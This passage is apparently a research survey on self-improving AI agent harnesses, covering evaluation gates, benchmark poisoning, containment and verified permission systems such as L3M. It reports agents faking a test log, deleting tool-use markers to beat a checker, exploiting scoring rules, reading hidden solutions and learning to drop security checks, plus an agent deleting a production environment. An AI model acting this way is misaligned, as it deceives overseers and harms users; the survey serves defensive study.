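Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that improve their harness by learning from failures. An edit that fixes failed tasks may break others that the agent used to solve. Their first gate therefore requires a large enough gain from previously failed tasks, as a share of all tasks, and an average change of at most δ on previously solved tasks (δ here is a limit on change, not a probability). The gate counts the whole of δ as a possible loss, even if the edit did no harm.

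This puts a ceiling on performance. Suppose an agent either succeeds or fails at each task, δ is 5 percentage points, and measurement errors add up to 1 point. Once the agent succeeds at about 94.3% of tasks, fixing its failures on the other 5.7% would gain too little to offset the possible loss and the errors. The gate then rejects every candidate, including one that would fix all the remaining failures.

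Cai and colleagues remove this ceiling by measuring how much each candidate loses on previously solved tasks and subtracting only that amount, plus an allowance for error. A candidate that does no harm can then pass. But the remaining gains become smaller near a perfect score, so they take more evaluations to detect. In the worst case, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the number of evaluations that any reliable gate needs. For Cai and colleagues' method, the number guaranteed to be enough roughly quadruples.

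Their experiment suggests that a gate can stall a system long before this. They generated 288 changes to an agent that solves data-science programming problems and tested them on 48 tasks at a time. Only two passed. When they tested all the changes several times on other tasks, about a third appeared to meet the same target. This share is very uncertain, and the target was lax because it allowed results on previously solved tasks to change by 50 points on average.

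They then retested three of the rejected candidates with further runs and confirmed that one was a real improvement, raising the overall score on those tasks by at least 5.6 points with 95% confidence. In the original test, its estimated gain from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but with only 48 tasks the lower confidence bound was 3.8, and the gate required 5. Rejecting it was right on that evidence, but the agent lost a useful change as a result.

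### Rare disasters, wrong scores and changing conditions

All these gates except the safe radius and Scrivens's classifiers judge a candidate by its average score, which hardly reflects rare disasters. Suppose a new version scores 2 points better but causes a catastrophe in one task out of 100,000. A test with 25,000 tasks has a 78% chance of missing this. If a catastrophe occurs during the test, it counts as one failed task, and the version will probably still pass. An agent that performs a million tasks a day would cause about ten catastrophes a day. Designers can add a separate test for catastrophes, but a version must complete about 300,000 tasks without one to show with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than one task in 100,000.

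A gate also cannot correct a bad score. A gate that scored versions by the number of tests they passed would accept an agent that cheated more often if a test were faulty, like the one in Vaid's experiments. More data would make this mistake more certain. Similarly, the certificate in the experiment with photographs covers accuracy on one pool of about 50,000 images. Wu and colleagues warn that a system given repeated feedback from such a pool may improve its score there without getting better at recognising other images.

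Finally, the test tasks have to resemble the tasks the system will face after the change. If 3% of the tasks are replaced by new kinds, a version's average score can fall by up to 3 points, enough to outweigh a 2-point gain. The change may cause such a shift, for example when users give an improved agent harder work. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) proposes a gate that corrects its test for the shift a change causes and rejects the change when the result is uncertain. According to Wu and colleagues, Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe. Cai and colleagues derive another correction, but designers can use it only if they know before release how much users' reactions could change the tasks.

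## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Most coding agents that rewrite themselves rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, to judge whether a change has helped. They use neither proofs nor a risk budget. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known example in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proofs because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help.

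The same family includes Gödel Agent, which modifies its own program while running, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists both.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The machine starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The model stays fixed throughout, so only the harness changes. Each round has five steps:

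1. The machine picks a parent from its archive of working agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but is never zero.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
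5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the machine discards it.

The gate in step 5 is very weak, because an agent that scores lower than its parent still joins the archive. The benchmark score mainly determines which agents have more children. Zhang and colleagues made the gate weak deliberately. Two ancestors of their best agent scored below their parents, and a version of the machine that always built on its latest agent did worse.

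After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which require changes to existing Python projects. The original agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a single passage instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and letting a model choose the best.

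These improvements also helped other models. The machine had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

### What its successors reached in 2026

In the original machine, agents cannot change the procedure in step 2, which its designers wrote for coding tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved this procedure into the code that the agents can edit. On Polyglot, the modified system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which was similar to the original machine's result.

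Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. They took agents that had evolved on two other tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them build agents for marking solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, the best new agents gave the right mark in 63% of cases. The original agent typically produced agents that scored zero in the same number of rounds. Transferring only the part that proposes changes gave almost the same gain, 62 points.

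Part of this gain came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the original agent did not do. The advantage also shrank when the agents could keep rewriting the part that proposes changes. After 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier experience probably gave the agents a head start but did not clearly raise the level they could reach.

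*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence used to propose each modification. The original machine bases each proposal on one failed attempt, which may have failed for a reason peculiar to that task. The new system can also compare one agent's attempts at different tasks, or attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the archive. If one agent tested its work before submitting it and succeeded, while another skipped testing and failed, the comparison points to testing as the missing step.

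This system raised the Polyglot score of the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the harness. Before any self-modification, the model was already far ahead of the 2025 machine. The evolved harness reached 96.9% with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applies self-modifying agents to research problems and reports four results that improved on published records in quantum information. Model usage for fourteen problems cost about $180 in total. None of the four results came from self-modification. Ganesan wrote the harness that produced them, and his adjustments between sessions were decisive for several. The system submitted only one change to itself to the gate that accepts or rejects modifications. The change added four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. It raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and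 left the score on another at 1.000, but the gate rejected it because it doubled the cost.

### What a good benchmark score establishes

A benchmark score measures how one version of an agent performed on particular tasks under a particular scoring rule. Predicting its performance on other tasks takes further evidence, and improvements are often smaller there. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its best Polyglot agent by results on a small subset of the tasks, where the score had risen 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points. The subset had about 50 tasks, which gives a score of 38% a standard error of about 7 points, so chance probably raised the chosen agent's score.

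Tests on a different benchmark are more informative. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%, although the machine had never used Polyglot to select it. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

A stricter gate can compare each candidate with the current version on two sets of tasks. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees records of its failures on only one set. The gate accepts an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises. Both scores ended higher than they started in all nine combinations of model and benchmark tested. For example, MiniMax M2.5's score on the hidden set of a command-line benchmark rose from 40.5% to 61.9%.

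This rule does not account for chance. If an edit has no effect and the scores vary randomly, each score has at least an even chance of not falling, so the gate accepts a useless edit at least about a quarter of the time. The gate also reuses the hidden set for every decision, and Wei and colleagues point out that keeping the tasks secret does not make up for this reuse. They add that a merger of several accepted edits needs its own fresh test.

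Small permitted losses can add up here, as they do in medical software, and so can cost increases. The Infinity Machine's gate lets a candidate score up to 0.03 less than the current version and cost up to 1.5 times as much, so five accepted changes could make the system more than seven times as expensive.

It is also unclear how much of the measured improvement comes from better harnesses. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, cites evidence that evolved harnesses may do no better than giving the original agent more computation for each task, and that they can fit the test tasks too closely. In Zhou's own experiments with text-based games, harness changes added 39.3 points on one set of tasks but nothing on the hardest game, NetHack, which was too difficult for the underlying model.

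### High scores without doing the task

Even a large, reliable gain is worthless if the score measures the wrong thing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found an example while trying to solve another problem. When given very long input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one case it ran no tests but wrote a fake log in which six tests passed, and then reported that it had fixed the fault.

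One experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve agents that would not invent tool results. The harness put markers in the record whenever the model used a tool. If the model produced these markers in its own text, it was imitating the record, so a checking program lowered the score. One agent earned the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from the record, despite instructions not to change them. The checking program then had nothing to find, even though the model could still invent results.

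The agents could not see the checking program, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that such exploits were more common when agents could see it. But hiding the program was not enough, because it relied on a record that the agent's own code produced. The evidence has to be protected as well as the program that checks it.

In the Infinity Machine, the scoring programs and the records they use are outside the agents' reach. Agents still exploited weak scoring rules four times:

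- One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of its five adjustable numbers into the program text as constants and so "reached" one.
- A scoring rule gave partial credit for near misses. An unconfirmed answer to a problem about quantum codes then scored higher than a confirmed one.
- In a search for planets, which dim a star slightly as they pass in front of it, agents submitted measurement errors as dips of 500% to 1,200%. A star cannot lose more than 100% of its light.
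- After Ganesan tightened the rules for that search, an agent noticed that they set no limit on claims based on one or two dips, and submitted 279 of them.

Two of the scoring programs remained exploitable for a full round before Ganesan repaired them. Of 104 recorded runs on the first fourteen problems, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, but eight of those gains came wholly or partly from scoring rules that Ganesan later corrected. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their own notes or reports, so reading these would have been an easy way to find it.

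A scorer can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. In one run, an agent chose the problem of sorting 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible and wrote the scoring rule. The record was 180 comparisons. The agent entered the ends of the scoring scale in the wrong order, so a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, less than the old record's 0.455. A test on known cases, a review by another agent and an independent check of the final answer all missed the mistake. It did no harm only because no agent found a solution with 179 comparisons.

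### Benchmarks as a route for an attack

The loopholes described so far were accidental, but someone could design a benchmark to make an agent worse. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden flaw that reappeared whenever the compiler translated a clean copy of its own code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether a benchmark could plant a similarly persistent flaw in a self-modifying agent.

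In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the attacker controls only the benchmark. Its tasks look like ordinary programming exercises, but code that performs a standard security check fails them. An agent that evolves on these tasks may therefore learn to leave out the check. Roesner and Kohno ran the evolved agents three times on each of ten new tasks, where including the check would not cause failure. For comparison, they also evolved agents on a harmless version of the benchmark.

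The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack in preliminary experiments. Its designers had instructed agents to propose general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, partly to prevent exploitation of the score. Roesner and Kohno changed this instruction to see what would happen without it. They did not need to change the instructions in Hyperagents or in SICA, another self-improving coding agent.

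| System | Model | Unsafe solutions after the poisoned benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered instruction | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered instruction | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 of 60 |

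None of the agents evolved on the harmless version produced unsafe code on these tasks. The affected agents also left out the check in most solutions to larger tasks where it was only a minor detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in one harness and unsafe in two others, so the choice of model is not a sufficient defence. Each combination was run only once or twice, so the experiments show that the attack can work but not how often it would.

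In SICA, a committee of three AI reviewers examines each change, but it let the harmful ones through. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers explicitly endorsed leaving out the check, and their objections were about complexity and testing. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer for security alone, it approved the change in the first generation, reasoning that the test environment required the change. In the next generation it insisted on keeping the check, and the resulting solutions were safe.

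Roesner and Kohno also evolved one affected agent from each system for four to ten more generations on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were unsafe afterwards.

| System | Same poisoned tasks | Harmless version | General security benchmark | Tasks aimed at this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered instruction | 29 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
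| Hyperagents | 29 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The harmless tasks did not remove the flaw because an agent passes them whether or not it performs the check. Even the general security benchmark, to which Roesner and Kohno had added a task about this check, made almost no difference. Only tasks written with knowledge of the flaw helped, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely. A developer who does not know that an agent has the flaw would not know which tasks to write.

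### Safety lost without an attacker

Agents can also become less safe by learning from ordinary experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution" and report it even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories. Others introduced security weaknesses when they created or reused tools.

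A customer-service agent might record that customers gave high ratings after refunds, and later offer refunds to people who had only asked a question. Each memory would be accurate, and nobody would have changed the model or its instructions. Similarly, a script that an agent wrote for its own test files may be unsafe when the agent reuses it on files from strangers.

Shao and colleagues describe misevolution as widespread. Roesner and Kohno consider the existing case studies limited, and their own comparison runs did not show a loss of safety. Eight runs on harmless benchmarks produced 240 solutions, none with unsafe code. But the runs lasted at most 12 generations, and the tests covered only one kind of flaw. The runs also changed only the agents' tools and instructions, not their long-term memories of dealing with users, where Shao and colleagues found one of the main problems.

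### When the model trains on its own output

All the coding agents described so far keep the model fixed, but in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025), a model generates data and then updates its own weights by training on that data. Training can give the model new knowledge and skills. Zhou's results with NetHack suggest that a harness cannot do this if the model lacks the ability to use the harness. Training on self-generated data also creates a feedback loop, because a mistake in one batch can influence the model that writes the next.

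Changes to a harness are easier to inspect than changes made by training. A person can read a harness's new text or code and compare it with the previous version, whereas training may slightly alter billions of numbers. Wei and colleagues note that finding out why two versions of a model behave differently can require further controlled experiments.

A single change is also easier to undo in a harness than in a trained model. Hyperagents could remove the harmful security instruction by deleting a few lines. A trained model has no such lines, so its developers can either restore the old weights and lose everything the model has learned since, or train it again and test whether the fault has gone.

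A reviewer who can read a harness may still be unable to predict its effects. In one SICA run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote itself an instruction to provide a way to switch off the security check "when needed", which a reviewer could reasonably have accepted. The agent then left the check out of all 30 solutions, although none of the tasks required leaving it out.

### Containment and what it assumes

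These projects mainly try to limit the damage that the next version of an agent can do during development and to keep the evaluation results trustworthy. They do not prove that the next version will be safe.

All of these systems run agents in isolation. The Darwin Gödel Machine sets strict time limits and restricts network access. Hyperagents adds limits on memory and computing power. The Infinity Machine gives each agent a fresh container, a closed-off computing environment, normally with no network connection. Relying on a container assumes that it has no exploitable flaws and that nothing inside it reveals the answers. The second assumption failed in the Polyglot set-up of both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Roesner and Kohno found that the containers still held the reference solutions in the project files' history, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes looked them up. They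 removed the history before their main experiments. The older models in the original studies may never have used it.

Isolation also protects the outside world only while the agent is in its container. The agents that left out the security check did nothing harmful there, but their code would cause harm later, when someone ran it elsewhere.

A second safeguard is to put the scorer beyond the agent's reach. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the container, so that an agent cannot alter the scorer or invent a record. This would have prevented the trick with the markers. It does not help when the scoring rule is wrong, as in the planet search, or when an attacker wrote the benchmark. The Infinity Machine therefore keeps some test data hidden from its agents where a task allows it. For problems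 with an exact answer, the hidden test reruns the same scoring program, so it has the same loopholes.

Saving every version lets developers return to an earlier one. The archives of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Infinity Machine both allow this, but someone has to notice the fault and find out when it began. In the runs that Roesner and Kohno describe for SICA and Hyperagents, the harmful instruction appeared within the first three generations, while benchmark scores were improving. Going back one or two versions from the end might still have left a developer with an affected agent. Restoring the agent also does not repair programs it has already written for other people.

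Human review is the last safeguard, and most projects use it sparingly. The Infinity Machine holds back for review any change to itself that raises the score by more than 0.3, treating so large a gain as suspicious. This rule would catch a sudden jump from a low score to a perfect one, but in the system's one real test, the existing version already scored 0.927 out of 1. No change could have gained more than 0.073 on those tasks, so even a completely fraudulent improvement would not have triggered a review. A series of small exploits could also avoid review if each stayed below the limit.

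Reviewing a sample of ordinary changes would avoid this blind spot. Roesner and Kohno cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited supervision by simulated human reviewers substantially reduced the loss of safety as agents evolved. Real reviewers may do less well if agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could eventually evolve too quickly for people to audit, which may make the safeguards in their own experiments impractical.

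## Software that proves limits on what a changing agent may do

Nobody can yet prove what a language model will do, but it is easier to prove what the software around it allows it to do. If that software gives an agent access to only one folder, the agent cannot delete files elsewhere, however it rewrites its instructions. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for self-evolving agents, is built on the principle that an agent may change what it can request but not what it is authorised to affect.

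Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, turn this principle into a short theorem. The user fixes a ceiling B, the set of all effects the agent may ever have, such as changing the files of one project. The agent's active permissions P can grow and shrink during the work, but a monitor always cuts them back to B. When the agent proposes an action a in state S, the monitor works out which effects the action requests, Req(a), and lets it through only if P contains them all. If Eff(S, a) is the set of effects the action really has, then

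Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The monitor never has to analyse the agent's program, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle, and the bound holds for every later version. It requires that every effect pass through the monitor, that the agent be unable to change the monitor, and that permissions passed on to other agents stay within the ceiling. The monitor must also never underestimate what an action does. This can fail if a tool keeps its name while the remote service behind it starts doing something new.

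In this scheme, only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. A record of good performance is not enough, because the agent may have helped produce it. Each grant also lists the kinds of change to the agent under which it remains valid. If the agent changes in any other way, for example by switching to another company's model, the monitor suspends the grant even if every requested effect is still below the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often this would interrupt useful work.

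### How L3M issues permissions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system from Amazon. L3M is a runtime, the program that starts agents, carries out their requests and stores their work. Its designers wrote it in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so they can prove theorems about the code that runs rather than about a separate mathematical model. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a system for protecting agents' memories, points out that a checked proof about a model does not establish that the deployed harness matches that model.

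A human writes the first grant, which might cover the files of one project and two websites. When the agent starts, L3M issues a permission token for each item in the grant and none for anything else. Each token is a value inside the program that records the permission's scope, such as the names of the two websites. Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs needs the matching token as an input. Only the part of L3M that defines a type of token can create one. When L3M is built, an automatic check rejects any other code that tries to create a token. L3M shows the model only the tools that its tokens cover, and checks the token's scope again just before a call reaches the operating system.

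Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the project to an attacker's server. Eisenach and colleagues assume that the model does whatever the page tells it to. The request still fails, because the network token does not include that server. But a hidden instruction could still make the model damage the project's files, which the grant allows.

### How an agent adds a tool without gaining authority

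An agent that keeps repeating the same steps can write them as a Lean program, which becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts. For example, a program could read every file in a folder and collect the notes marked "TODO". Every Lean program has a type, which normally describes its inputs and outputs. In L3M the type also states what kinds of access the program needs, here only reading files. L3M makes three checks before it offers the tool to the model:

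1. The program must be a single expression that uses only approved building blocks. L3M checks its form first, because merely loading Lean code can run parts of it.
2. The program must match its type. It can act on the outside world only through functions that L3M hands to it, and L3M hands over only those for the declared kinds of access. A TODO collector that also tried to fetch a web page would fail this check.
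3. The agent's existing tokens must cover the declared access.

The new tool then works with the tokens the agent already holds. It can save the agent many model calls, but, as Eisenach and colleagues point out, it cannot reach anything the agent could not reach before.

Agents can also start other agents. L3M rejects a child whose requested grant is wider than its parent's. The parent lends the child part of its "fuel", a budget counted in model calls. A parent with 100 calls might lend 40 to one child and 30 to another, leaving 30 for itself.

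### What the theorems rest on and leave open

The proofs of all the main guarantees rest on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof.

| Guarantee | What the proof rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File tools cannot use a path that leads out of the agent's folders | The kernel | The theorem covers only the text of the path. A check at run time has to catch links that redirect to another folder. |
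| A new child's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent can grant itself anything | The kernel, for records that agents can write | A human can widen a grant later. A later grant from an agent must stay within that agent's own grant, but not within every ancestor's. |
| L3M issues a token only for a permission in the grant | The kernel | The automatic check on the code prevents forged tokens, but there is no proof that it always works. |
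| An agent and its descendants cannot spend more fuel than the agent started with | The kernel | The proof covers one round of lending, not later loans and repayments. |
| A new tool uses only approved building blocks | The kernel | The proof covers those the program names directly. It trusts the software that loads the program and calls the operating system. |
| L3M reviews every call that it cannot undo and no token limits | The kernel | This holds under the default settings, which the human can change. |
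| L3M can restore a file that an agent has changed | The kernel, and the assumption that the storage system Git returns what it stored | L3M cannot take back anything that has left the computer. |

A child agent gets access to its parent's own work, which the parent's stored grant does not list. Eisenach and colleagues therefore prove the second guarantee in a form that allows for this extra access at each level. They also give a counterexample to the stronger, more obvious version, that every descendant's grant lies within the first agent's stored grant.

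Each theorem covers only one check, not a whole session. The claim that the checks together confine an agent rests on an informal argument supported by tests. In particular, nobody has proved that a malicious program cannot do harm while L3M is loading it.

An agent could also work on L3M's own source code. If a change makes one of the theorems false, the new version will not build unless the agent also weakens the theorem. The theorem statements therefore belong in the protected part, and Eisenach and colleagues recommend that someone other than the agent control them. They describe how agents could use L3M to improve one another's instructions and tools, but report no measured gains from this.

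### What the limits cost

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. For comparison, they ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with all its permission checks switched off. Every system used the model Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| System | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
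| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 |
| L3M with a shell, review, unresolved calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 |
| L3M with a shell, review, unresolved calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 |
| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 |

A shell lets an agent run almost any command. Without the shell, L3M could undo the effects of every tool or limit them with a token, so no action needed review. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that such tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. But only about half as many attempts succeeded with them as with the shell (18 compared with 34). The self-written tools made a difference of one task out of 37, which could easily be chance.

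L3M's designers had not yet tuned its instructions, and only Claude Code's shell could use the network, so the gap between the two systems does not measure the effect of the limits.

In the runs with review, a second model examined every shell call and could suggest a safer way to do the same work. Only 2.4% of calls would have gone to a human, because the two models settled the rest. This matters because people tend to approve almost everything they are asked about. Eisenach and colleagues cite an approval rate of about 93% for Claude Code's requests. Review had no clear effect on the success rate, but each reviewed shell call required about 2.6 extra model calls.

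*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean. On one benchmark, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents made none. A correct checker blocks every forbidden call, so the more informative result is that the agents' success rate did not change significantly. None of these runs included an attack. *AgentCap* (2026), which uses signed permission tokens, reports that no attack in two benchmarks succeeded against GPT-5.4.

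### One budget for a whole family of agents

L3M divides fuel among an agent's children, but each child can receive all of its parent's other permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, use an example to explain why such copying is a problem. An agent is allowed to spend up to 100 units on payments and run one process that submits them. It produces two successors, both with harmless changes. A gate that examines each successor separately approves both and gives each the original permissions. Together, they can spend 200 units and run two payment processes, although neither approval was a mistake on its own.

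Zhu and Wang's solution is a shared ledger that the agents cannot edit. It divides permissions among successors instead of copying them. For a grant of 100 units, it maintains the invariant

units already spent by all versions + units that active versions may still spend ≤ 100

Every protected action must go through a broker, a program that checks the ledger and records the units used in the same step. If an agent uses 10 units, the amount used rises by 10 and the amount remaining falls by 10, so the total stays the same.

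Suppose the grant covers buying data and renting computers, and the first version has spent 25 units.

- If a new version replaces it, the new version gets at most the remaining 75. The ledger blocks further spending by the old version while it prepares the handover. It then ends the old version's permissions and activates the new one's in a single step, so the two can never spend at the same time.
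- If the first version forks into two successors, it loses its own permissions and the successors share the 75 units. One might get 40 units for buying data and the other 35 for renting computers. In Zhu and Wang's prototype, two active versions cannot hold the same kind of permission. In their original example, only one successor could therefore submit payments.
- If the developers later roll back to the first version's code, the ledger treats the restored program as a new version. It needs a new approval, and it does not get the 25 units back.

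Each version's record also lists all its ancestors. If someone revokes a version, the broker rejects the next action of every descendant, even one that was offline during the revocation. People can issue a new grant once no version is active. The new grant restarts the count of units spent, so the ledger does not limit total spending across grants.

### The assumptions and tests behind the ledger

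Zhu and Wang prove that the invariant survives any sequence of these changes. Their theorem therefore covers a whole history, unlike L3M's theorem about fuel, but it concerns an abstract ledger and not the code that runs. It has ten assumptions, which amount to the following:

- Every protected action passes through a broker, which checks for revoked ancestors and takes account of every detail that the rules depend on.
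- Nobody can forge or rewrite the records, and every version except the first under a grant has exactly one recorded parent.
- Each change to the ledger happens completely or not at all, and repeating a request does not charge for it twice.
- The evidence in favour of a new version comes from someone whom its proposer does not control.
- The ledger accepts a handover only if the new allocations stay within the limits.

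The last assumption already contains much of the conclusion, but the proof is still useful because it shows that these rules are enough. Building a system that follows them is harder. The prototype follows them only in part and, for example, does not verify who is sending a request.

Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should reject, and it was right every time. A simple rule that judged each successor separately was right in 29 cases, and a rule that rejected every changed program was right in 18. Because Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the simple rules, these results show that the prototype follows its design, but not how often the simple rules would fail in practice. They also interrupted a replacement at 16 different points. After each restart, the prototype had exactly one active version, which was the old one 12 times and the new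 one 4 times.

In another test, Zhu and Wang wrote one edit to the Darwin Gödel Machine themselves, applied it with the machine's own editing tool and started the changed copy. The ledger activated the copy, and the broker then rejected an action by the original. Zhu and Wang did not run the machine's evolution loop, so no agent designed a change. They also did not build the broker into the machine's software, so the test does not show whether an agent could have bypassed it.

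### Harm within the permissions

An agent can cause serious damage without exceeding its permissions. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro make some changes in December 2025, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, because the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget reports that Amazon also disputed the scale of the outage, saying there was only one and it affected a single service in one of its 39 regions. If Kiro did delete the environment, its permissions allowed it to, so a proof that it would stay within them would not have prevented the outage.

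L3M might not have prevented it either. By default, it reviews actions it cannot undo, unless a token limits their reach. A tool that could delete only one named environment would therefore run without review, even if customers depended on that environment.

Some actions cause harm only later. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the agents that left out a security check were only writing code, and any coding agent must be allowed to write code. L3M can separate writing code from running it, so that one agent builds a program and another can run it but not change it. A human can also approve the exact contents of a build file, so that any later edit cancels the approval. But the human still has to notice that the security check is missing.

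Two harmless permissions can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read private code and use the web can leak the code. Eisenach and colleagues suggest giving each permission to a separate agent and letting the two communicate only by mail. If the code-reading agent's messages have a fixed total length of 100 bytes, at most 800 bits of information about the code can leak, however much the other agent sends out. This assumes that the code-reading agent cannot signal in any other way, such as by the timing of its messages. L3M does not yet enforce a limit of this kind. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists the two main unsolved problems as limiting the combined effect of many actions and enforcing permissions while an agent is running.

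### Paths around the checks, and bugs beneath them

Enforcement fails if an effect can take a path that nobody checks. L3M's designers acknowledge that an agent that can read a password could copy it into a file it is allowed to publish. Anyone who finds the file can use the password outside L3M, where no token applies. A human can also grant an agent an unrestricted shell, which bypasses the tokens.

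Even a complete set of checks depends on the software and hardware underneath. L3M relies on Lean's kernel and compiler, the Linux operating system, Git, several other programs and some C code, all of which rely on the processor. Eisenach and colleagues built the version they describe with Lean 4.32.0. In July 2026, Lean's developers released two updates to that version, each fixing a fault in the kernel (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026; The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). Both faults let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. The first added little to what such a program could already do. The second worked even against the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs.

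These faults do not suggest that L3M's theorems are false, because exploiting them takes a deliberate attack. They would matter more if an agent supplied its own proofs for changes to L3M. The agent could then have used either fault to get a harmful change past the kernel.

The code that supports a Lean program while it runs can fail too. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a test of a compression program that came with a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original. A Claude agent tested the program with more than 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program uses. Lean's developers fixed the error in April 2026 in version 4.29.1 (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.29.1*, 2026), which is earlier than the version L3M uses.

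## AI companies whose models help build the next model

L3M can keep an agent out of files it doesn't need, but such limits are of little use when the agent's permitted work is to help build the next AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their current models to write code, run experiments and monitor training, then give the same work to the next model once it is ready. The complete version of this loop would be recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs and builds a better one. In late 2026, people at these companies were still directing the experiments and reviewing code.

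### How much of the work the models do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

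OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development", as quoted in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). An OpenAI employee cited in Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) said the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, while people direct the experiments.

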